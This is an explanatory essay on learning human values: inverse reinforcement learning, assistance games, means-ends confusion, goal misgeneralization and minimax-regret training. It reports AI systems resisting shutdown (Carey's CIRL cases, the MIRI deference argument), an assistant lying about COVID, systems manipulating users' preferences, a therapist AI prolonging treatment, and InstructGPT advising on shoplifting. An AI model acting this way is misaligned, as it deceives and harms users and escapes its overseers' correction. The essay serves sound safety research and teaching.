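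Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the policy. It has to specify that smoking is a lapse and running isn't, and how far Tom falls short of his own wishes in every other situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of those people would have to include such details. The claim that the true pair is more complex is a conjecture, while the result about the first three pairs has been proved for "reasonable" programming languages. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, but they would first have to know the pair.

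### What assumptions would narrow it down?

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share beliefs, not learned from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. A machine would need some of these *normative assumptions* too.

One such assumption is that the steps of a person's reasoning reveal their aim. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may think, from the cards, that she will probably win, and want his money. Or she may think, from his manner, that he has the four tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Both rewards explain the call, although they are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice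 was reasoning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but that requires correctly identifying which parts of her brain represent what.

Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough to work out what people prefer. One had made a sandwich with a knife that morning and argued that this alone rules out any reward under which the commenter wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that particular rewards are easy to reject and that it takes little to exclude the extreme pairs. But he expected a great many other wrong pairs to remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Another commenter pointed out that even the assumption that "people are fairly good at getting what they want" can mislead. If human actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a machine with this assumption would infer that people want that future.

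Neither side settled how many assumptions are enough. The theorem shows that behaviour and simplicity alone are not enough to identify what people prefer. Armstrong himself wrote that he wanted to make IRL work, not discard it.

In practice, the most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which holds that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a run is worth 2 to Tom and staying in bed is worth 1, he runs about 73% of the time. In this model, his errors are random, so they average out over many mornings. But his smoking is a regular lapse, so a learner using this model would mistake it for a strong preference.

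People's preferences are also hard to infer while they are still learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. In general, an observer can infer this person's favourite action in each situation but nothing about how they rank the others. The paper proves stronger guarantees for a noisily rational learner, but notes that such a person would need to know the value of every option perfectly, which is unrealistic for someone still learning.

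Beliefs cause a similar problem. Tom may smoke because he enjoys it more than he fears the harm, or because he thinks it does little harm. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that observers can't recover both preferences and beliefs from behaviour without further assumptions. If they know one, they may be able to infer the other. For example, researchers estimated what professional tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted to win the game.

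A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a pack of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one on the bottom shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both may infer that she likes to spend more. In the worst case, her choice is the worst, by her true reward, of the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot's beliefs shift strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. The paper proves that some errors of this kind do no harm on average, so designers may be able to err in the safer direction.

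### Means mistaken for ends

Observers can misread what a person prefers even when that person makes no mistakes, as with Miriam, who values a flu vaccination only because it prevents flu. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives another example, in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

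We might expect a machine that confuses the two to be slightly annoying and otherwise harmless, since it would still pursue things that Alice chooses. A small decision problem in Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, shows that it can be much worse than that. An agent moves among three states:

- In the *common state* the reward is 0. The agent can stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
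- At the *instrumental goal* (the means) the reward is −1. The agent can stay, or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the *terminal goal* (the end) the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy for this is always to move. The agent then spends a fraction 1/(1 + 2ε) of its time in the common state and ε/(1 + 2ε) in each of the other two, for an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With the notes' values of M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this is 19/17, or about 1.12. Under the worst policy, the agent goes to the means and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

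Suppose the learned reward is right except at the means, where it gives M/20 instead of −1. With M = 20, this is a reward of 1, which is small compared with the reward of 20 at the end.

| ε | Always move: true average | Always move: learned average | Stay at the means: true average | Stay at the means: learned average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 1.12 | 1.24 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 1/100 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −1 | 1.00 |

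When ε is 1/15, moving still scores higher on the learned reward, and the agent behaves well. When ε is 1/100, reaching the end sends the agent back to wait about a hundred steps, while staying at the means earns a learned reward of 1 at every step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets the worst possible true result. Marklund and colleagues prove a condition which implies that this error traps the agent whenever ε is below 1/19.

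A common way of learning rewards produces a much larger error. Developers show people two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward on the assumption that people compare the total reward earned within each clip. Van Roy describes a robot that has to reach a treasure. If the robot doesn't reach it in either clip, both totals are zero, and the model predicts that people have no preference. But people are likely to choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. The model can fit this choice only by treating being close to the treasure as rewarding in itself.

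Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point and take the future into account, then in the limit of unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function (expected future reward, in the RL sense) apart from a constant. In the three-state problem with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the learned rewards are 0 for the common state, about 16.8 for the means and about 18.9 for the end. The agent can get a learned reward of about 16.8 per step by staying at the means, or about 2.1 by always moving. Even a blend of 87% true reward and 13% value keeps the agent at the means.

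Something like this has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it with a reward learned from people, and the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the ladder had become an end in itself.

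Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A system that has learned to value the short periods of resistance could keep prompting them indefinitely, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

The danger arises only if the agent can't revisit the end often but can repeat the means, and repeating the means earns a true reward well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state problem, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. One remedy is to model people's choices as depending on both the reward within a clip and the value of where it ends, and to learn the two separately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly.

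Comparisons are also limited in a more basic way, because they reveal only differences in reward, and only among the kinds of things people compared (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The survey says these rewards can produce useful policies but warns against treating them as a measure of people's welfare. Separately, people can rate an answer wrongly.

### Preferences that conflict, change or form on the spot

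People's preferences are often less orderly than the fixed reward we have assumed so far. Sotala mentions a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds frequently point at the tray with five treats and get the one with two, although they understand the rule. Judging by their choices alone, they would seem to prefer fewer treats. A drug user may want a drug and also want not to want it. Wanting and liking also rely on different brain processes, so someone can crave a thing without enjoying it, and a list of their choices doesn't distinguish wanting from liking.

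Asking people doesn't always help, because their answers can depend on how they're asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when researchers argued for one answer. An observer could count either their first or second answer as the real preference, and can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

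*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) holds that experience, social life and people's inferences about themselves continually shape their preferences, and that even rational choice is a norm that people learn from their society. If this is right, IRL is wrong to assume that a person already has a reward function and acts to satisfy it.

People may also have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. Suppose that Nadia can't choose between a job in Oslo and one in Lisbon. If she found them equally good, an extra €100 a year for the Oslo job would lead her to choose it, but such a small raise probably wouldn't. Her preferences are *incomplete*, and a machine that gives each job a single number must either rank one above the other or treat them as equal, though she does neither.

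A machine that learns changeable preferences may also gain by changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then naively conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. Suppose serving Tom's present wants is worth at most 5, while giving him new wants that are easy to satisfy is worth 1,000 if those wants are genuine and zero otherwise. Even if the system puts the chance that they are genuine at only 1%, changing him has an expected value of 10, which is still higher than 5. To avoid this, designers have to decide in advance which changes of mind count as legitimate, and they can't infer that from behaviour.

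### Predicting values that nobody has shown

A machine will also meet situations in which nobody has shown a preference. De Font-Reaulx has never had a scorpion in his bedroom or had to run away from one, so no record of his behaviour shows how he would feel about it. This problem grows as systems become more capable, because they can bring about outcomes that have never occurred. Statistics about other people work well for recommending music, but they can't cover unprecedented events.

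De Font-Reaulx argues that values are predictable because they depend on one another. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from things the cousin probably values, such as health. A machine with a good model of how outcomes affect each other could infer in the same way how people would feel about a new technology or an unfamiliar kind of disaster. Most people would object to a global catastrophe because it would destroy so much else that they care about, and a machine could predict this without having observed such a catastrophe.

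Sotala gives the example of American property law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every long flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A machine that had learned only the old rule would have grounded the aeroplanes, but one that had learned why landowners cared about control could have inferred that high-altitude flights did them little harm.

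This kind of inference is a good answer to the worry that human values are a long list of unrelated items. It helps less with the planner-reward problem, because the machine must already have some values right to infer others from them. It also assumes that the machine divides up the world in roughly the way people do, and whether it does is a separate question. Scorpions are an easy case, and the inference is less certain where people's basic values differ.

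De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should act on what a person wants now or on what they would want if they knew the facts. Suppose that Tom smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is harmless. A machine that has learned the structure of his values can infer both what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the truth, but it still has to choose which to act on.

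### Asking instead of guessing

Perhaps a machine doesn't have to get all this right in advance. Van Roy observes that when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, the genie could have asked whether he was sure, "even food?" Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a formal version of this proposal, called an *assistance game*, in 2016. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the game, a human and a robot take turns acting and share one reward function. The reward depends on θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it sees what the human does.

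We can calculate how strong the robot's reason to ask questions is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts the burden of the interaction from the value of the result. Suppose that Tom asks the health assistant to plan a run. The right kind of run is worth 10, the wrong kind is worth 2, and the bother of a question subtracts 1. If the assistant is 60% sure that he wants a gentle run, guessing is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, while asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask. Once it is more than 87.5% sure, it should go ahead without asking.

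For the same reason, the robot has an incentive to let people stop it. If a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance of being worth −20, carrying it out regardless is worth 4 on average. Letting a well-informed user veto it is worth 8 on average, because she will stop the plan if it is bad.

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in small settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025) demonstrated a method on a more complex one, in which an assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without knowing what the person has in mind. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's success depends on the true reward and not on the person's feedback. But the assistant needs an accurate model of how people act on their wants. This model is the planner, so assistance games need the same kind of assumption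 as IRL.

The structure of the reward can also cause problems. In the usual game, the human has a single number for each outcome, but Nadia has no such numbers for her two jobs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that assistants should allow for incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty.

### When the right answer is missing

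A robot can consider only the possible goals that its designers gave it. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but none of the goals the robot can consider includes its distance from her. The robot assumes that one of them is correct, so it responds to the push by changing its goal in a way she didn't intend.

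Such a robot can become very confident in a false hypothesis. Suppose it has two hypotheses, one that she cares about the arm's height and the other that she cares about its speed. Each of her pushes has a 2% chance of occurring if she cares about height and a 1% chance if she cares about speed, so both hypotheses explain her behaviour badly, but each push still doubles the odds in favour of height. If the robot starts out considering the two equally likely, then after ten pushes the odds are 1,024 to 1, and it is 99.9% sure that she cares about height, which is false. An assistant that asks questions only when it is less than 87.5% sure would have stopped asking after the third push.

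The robot can also use these low probabilities to limit the problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that the robot track how well its best hypothesis explains what people do, and learn less from them when the fit is poor. In the 2018 work, researchers tried a related method with people and a real robot arm, and it reduced unintended learning. This can keep the robot from learning the wrong preference, but it doesn't teach the robot the right one, so the person may have to keep pushing the arm away.

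Researchers disagree about what this means for more capable systems. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley over assistance games, which Russell's group favours. The institute argues that a robot defers to people only while it can still learn from them, so once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to let them switch it off. In the essay's example, an AI system sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in what it takes to be humanity's favourite colour.

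Defenders can reply that a robot that has finished learning is right, and nobody needs to stop it, if its hypotheses included the true reward and its model of people was accurate. The disagreement is largely about how likely designers are to meet those two conditions. The planner-reward result is a reason for doubt, because designers can't tell from the data whether the model of people is accurate.

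Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because its programmers made an error in the set of possible rewards. The people giving the command may know that something is wrong, but the robot's hypotheses leave it no way to treat the command as evidence of the error. Carey argues that obedience should rest on weaker assumptions, for instance that programmers have correctly built one small, verified module, rather than the whole set of possible rewards.

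## How can a system train well and still learn the wrong goal?

Suppose designers avoid all these problems and give a system a reward that is right in every situation. The system can still learn the wrong goal, because training can favour one goal over another only in situations where the two would lead to different actions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Suppose the designers give it a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. The mouse could learn to find the cheese, as the designers intended, or to go to the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns an average reward of 0.99 in training. In a new set of mazes, half of which have the cheese somewhere else, its average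 falls to 0.5.

In training, going to the cheese and going to the corner differ by only 0.01 in average reward. If the mouse practises on batches of 256 mazes, going to the corner misses the cheese in two or three mazes in a typical batch. If the cheese were out of the corner in only one maze in 100,000, the mouse would meet such a maze about once in 390 batches. If the cheese were always in the corner, both goals would earn the same reward, and further training would not help.

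Designers can easily overlook a condition that never varies in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. The assistant has learned to arrange restaurant meals, so it tries to talk her into one by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

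The problem doesn't depend on neural networks. In another of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights that explain a user's past choices. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Both times the assistant has seen her choose, she took the only non-stop flight, which was at night. The weights +1, −5 and +2 also predict both choices. On the first occasion, her true weights give the chosen flight a score of −10 and the other two −12 and −13, while the alternative weights give them 9, 1 and 3. An assistant with the alternative weights also avoids stops, but when several non-stop flights are available, it books her an expensive one at night.

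### CoinRun and other early demonstrations

Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in RL agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which they later expanded into *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested it on levels where they had put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, but it ran past the coin.

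They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. A reader who commented on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco, noticed that 2% cut these failures to about a third, and that the agents died or got stuck more often. The reader suggested that an agent may learn from a few moved coins that running right isn't enough before it is skilled enough to do anything better.

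When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they varied how far the coin could move. An agent that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a test level. They also tested the original agent with an invisible coin, and its reward hardly changed. This suggests the agent had been picking up coins by running into them on its way to the end.

In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate doesn't show that it had even partly learned to seek coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

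Koch and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest used up one key and earned the agent a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen display of the keys it already had. It treated collecting keys as an end rather than a means, though it had never been rewarded for picking one up.

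### A bad guide and a needless question

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in other kinds of system. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in the right order, which it wasn't given at the start. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem.

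Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?", shows that the failure can occur without RL or any change to a model's weights. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, although every sample dialogue had two. It asked needless questions only when an expression had no unknowns, although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables.

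In two other experiments, the agent's success created the unfamiliar situation. One agent collected apples in a small grid while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it should have concentrated on apples. Agents that trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

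The other agent earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer remained. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

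A last example is harder to classify. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, and then answered a harmful one the same way. But during training OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this, in which case the fault was in the reward.

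Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they point out that these examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. But another team had built the agent that follows its partner for a different purpose, so Shah and colleagues count it as an example found "in the wild".

### Why a good average permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn the argument about the mouse into a theorem. They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended goal. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the rival goal falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than some amount C.

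Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and scale the rewards so that the total for each level is between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it ends with one whose average reward is within ε of the best. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the rival goal perfectly after deployment, and its average reward there is more than βC below the best.

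The proof bounds the average loss of a policy that pursues the rival goal. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in a distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the policy is good enough for training to end with it. For the mouse, α is 0.01, so training can end with the corner goal if ε is at least 0.01.

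This establishes only that training can end with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which goal the learner finds easier.

### Why worst-case regret excludes it

The mouse's failures are rare, so they barely change the average. We can detect them by looking at regret, the shortfall from the best available reward, on the worst level instead of the average one.

| Policy | Average reward, 1% of mazes distinguishing | Average reward, 50% distinguishing | Worst-case regret |
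|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the mouse against an adversary, a second program that chooses mazes where the mouse's regret is highest. The mouse tries to keep this maximum regret as low as possible, an objective called *minimax regret*. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary puts the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it.

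Their second theorem guarantees that this works under ideal conditions. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy takes the best route in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings the mouse's worst-case regret within ε of zero, its average regret is at most ε on any mix of mazes, including the mix it meets after deployment. With an ε of 0.01, training can't end with a mouse that always goes to the corner, because that mouse's worst-case regret is 1.

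An adversary that minimises reward tends to choose mazes that can't be solved. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns zero, the lowest possible reward, and the mouse has nothing to learn. The regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing it. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimised reward, usually about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

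The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find or build distinguishing levels and the reward is right in those levels, which may be rare cases the designers never considered. If the agent can't see everything relevant, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker.

Whether a regret counts as small also depends on the standard of comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a result with the best possible one doesn't separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0. An agent with a regret of 50 has done good if the best possible result was 100, but has done serious harm if the best was 10. They propose comparing an agent's results with what would have happened without the agent.

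### How far do rare distinguishing cases help?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on such levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, worked only when distinguishing levels were fairly common.

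| Game | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in just 2% of levels made a large difference, so the share needed varies by task. Even within one game, it depends on how prominent the rival goal is in what the agent sees. More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem when one level in 1,000 distinguished the two goals. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

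The researchers tried two kinds of adversary. The first stored levels where the agent's regret was high and made the agent replay them. The second also made edited copies of these levels, for example by moving a wall. Both usually gave the agent many more distinguishing levels than the original mix did. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The best combination was the editing adversary and a program that calculated the highest possible reward for each level. It was robust in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

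Such a program is available for small mazes, but designers of real systems would usually have to estimate the best possible reward. The researchers tried using the highest reward that the agent had ever earned on the level. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. An agent is unlikely to do well by chance on a level with few chests, so its highest past reward is low, and the adversary underestimates the agent's regret.

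None of the methods could correct the goal when the mix had no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any. When the researchers let the edits move the cheese freely, the editing adversary succeeded even from such a mix. Some agents still missed the cheese in a few places, though they found it in most, when the researchers tested them on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was.

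All of this supports training on more varied situations, although variety may also encourage a system to make reward itself its goal. Variety is much harder to arrange for a system that works in the world at large, because designers would have to think in advance of conditions such as peace or a working water supply, and then vary them.

If designers can't produce the distinguishing cases, an agent could ask for help when it meets one. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found that asking for help consistently improved an agent's performance in CoinRun. But when the agent used its internal state to decide when to ask, it asked only after it had made mistakes.

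### Is "wrong goal" only our description?

A sceptic could argue that none of these agents has a wrong goal. In training, the CoinRun agent saw the coin only at the end of a level, so it could not learn whether the coin or the end mattered. On this view, the agent has failed to generalise, and "it is trying to reach the end" is just our way of describing what it does.

Studies of the agent's internal workings give the sceptic some support. Trinh and Nguyen found signs that its internal state does not represent the coin at all. Koch and colleagues found that its learned value estimate was highest at the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although an agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there. Its actions fit the goal "move right" and its value estimate fits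 "get to the wall", so no single goal describes the whole agent.

One way to answer the sceptic is to test whether the behaviour is better explained by an agent with a goal or by a device with fixed rules. Koch and colleagues tried this in a simple grid with hand-constructed paths. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a system that reliably went to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and wandered at random elsewhere. The method therefore distinguishes the two kinds of failure, though the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

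In the maze games, too, the agents that failed seem to have learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the rival goals, which they had never used as rewards. The agents that did badly on the intended goal did well on the rival one, whereas an agent that had simply broken down should do badly on both.

The difference also affects how much harm a failure does. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

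The sceptic may still be right about particular cases. Goal misgeneralisation requires a system that is still capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable if a little further training would make it do the task well. If the CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin, it might need a lot of training to seek one, and its failure would then be partly a lack of ability. Researchers could check by briefly retraining a finished agent on levels with the coin moved and comparing its progress with that of an agent starting from scratch.

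Whether a learned goal is wrong also depends on what the designers intended, which the training data may not show. In another maze game, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow gem, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star. This was a mistake if the designers wanted the agent to seek gems, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training rewards fit both goals. Because the rewards did not favour colour over shape, the agent's preference for colour must have come from the way it learns.

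## What makes one goal easier to learn than another?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias can depend on how long a rule's description is, how easily the learner can pick out the features the rule uses, which features it learns first, and what it learned in earlier training.

### Short descriptions

A learner with a *simplicity bias* favours rules that have short descriptions. For the mouse that searches mazes for cheese, "go to the top-left corner" needs only a fixed location, while "go to the cheese" needs a way to recognise cheese. Suppose the corner rule takes 20 bits to write down and the cheese rule takes 30. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both rules describe good behaviour, and the corner rule is shorter. If the cheese is elsewhere in a few mazes, the learner could keep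 the corner rule and add a list of exceptions. At 4 bits per exception, the corner rule takes 28 bits with two exceptions, which is still shorter than the cheese rule, but 32 bits with three, which is longer.

Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, although they do not measure simplicity in bits. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found this bias. In other work it describes, networks sometimes relied on a feature with a linear relationship to the right answer, even though a feature with a more complicated relationship was more reliable. When two features were equally reliable, networks typically favoured the one that was easier to read off from their internal state before training.

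The length of a description also depends on the language used. People have a short word for cheese, but an untrained network has to learn to detect it from pixels. A goal that is simple for a person may therefore be complicated for a network, or vice versa.

### Simple for a person, simple for a machine

Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, uses their mistake as a warning about predicting what any unfamiliar process will produce. The biologist Michael Wade later tested selection between groups in laboratory populations of flour beetles, repeatedly selecting the smallest populations in some lines and the largest in others. After nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the lines selected for large populations and 20 in those selected for small ones, according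 to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. Adults in the lines selected for small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae.

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* explains why the biologists had not thought of cannibalism. It describes the brain as a search process that goes straight to plans its owner would rank highly. Someone whose tribe is running short of food soon thinks of limiting each couple to one child. They never think of having as many children as possible and eating the neighbours' daughters, because that plan ranks so low by human standards. Natural selection does not search in order of human preference, and the two plans seem about equally simple as mutations.

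The beetle populations became small in different ways. Wade reported that some of the small populations ate more of their young than unselected populations did, while others developed more slowly or had lower fertility. He had selected only for low population size, which many different traits can produce. Lower fertility resembles the restraint that the biologists had imagined, so selection can produce a solution that people find natural, but the biologists had no good reason to expect that one in particular.

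One reader objected that people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and kept them from having children, so harsh solutions do occur to humans. Yudkowsky replied that he had only claimed the cannibal plan would not occur to his reader and had not occurred to the biologists. What seems obvious evidently varies between people too. The essay gives us a reason to distrust our intuitions about which goal will be simple for a network, but we need measurements to find out which goal that is.

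### Features that are easy to extract

Researchers have measured this difference in image classifiers. People classify solid objects mainly by shape, whereas networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely mainly on texture. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled.

Hermann and colleagues explain cases like this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They created artificial data in which they could vary the two separately. Each item belonged to one of two classes and had a core feature z₁ and a shortcut feature z₂. The sign of the core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The researchers then combined the features into a list of 100 numbers,

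x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and the multipliers α₁ and α₂ determine how strongly each feature shows up. Raising α₂ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable.

Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's multiplier was 64 times as large as the core feature's, they relied on the shortcut too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature. Linear networks had little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it. The researchers also proved, for very wide two-layer networks and under simplifying assumptions, that the bias is absent from linear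 networks and present in a common nonlinear kind.

They found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour represented one of the two features. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. This may be why classifiers often rely on the background of a photograph, which takes up more of the picture than the object in front.

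For the mouse, the corner is a 99% reliable guide to the reward and the cheese is 100% reliable. If availability can outweigh a gap of five percentage points in a classifier, it could plausibly outweigh one point here. Availability may also explain why ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing mazes to overcome the corner goal as the dish goal.

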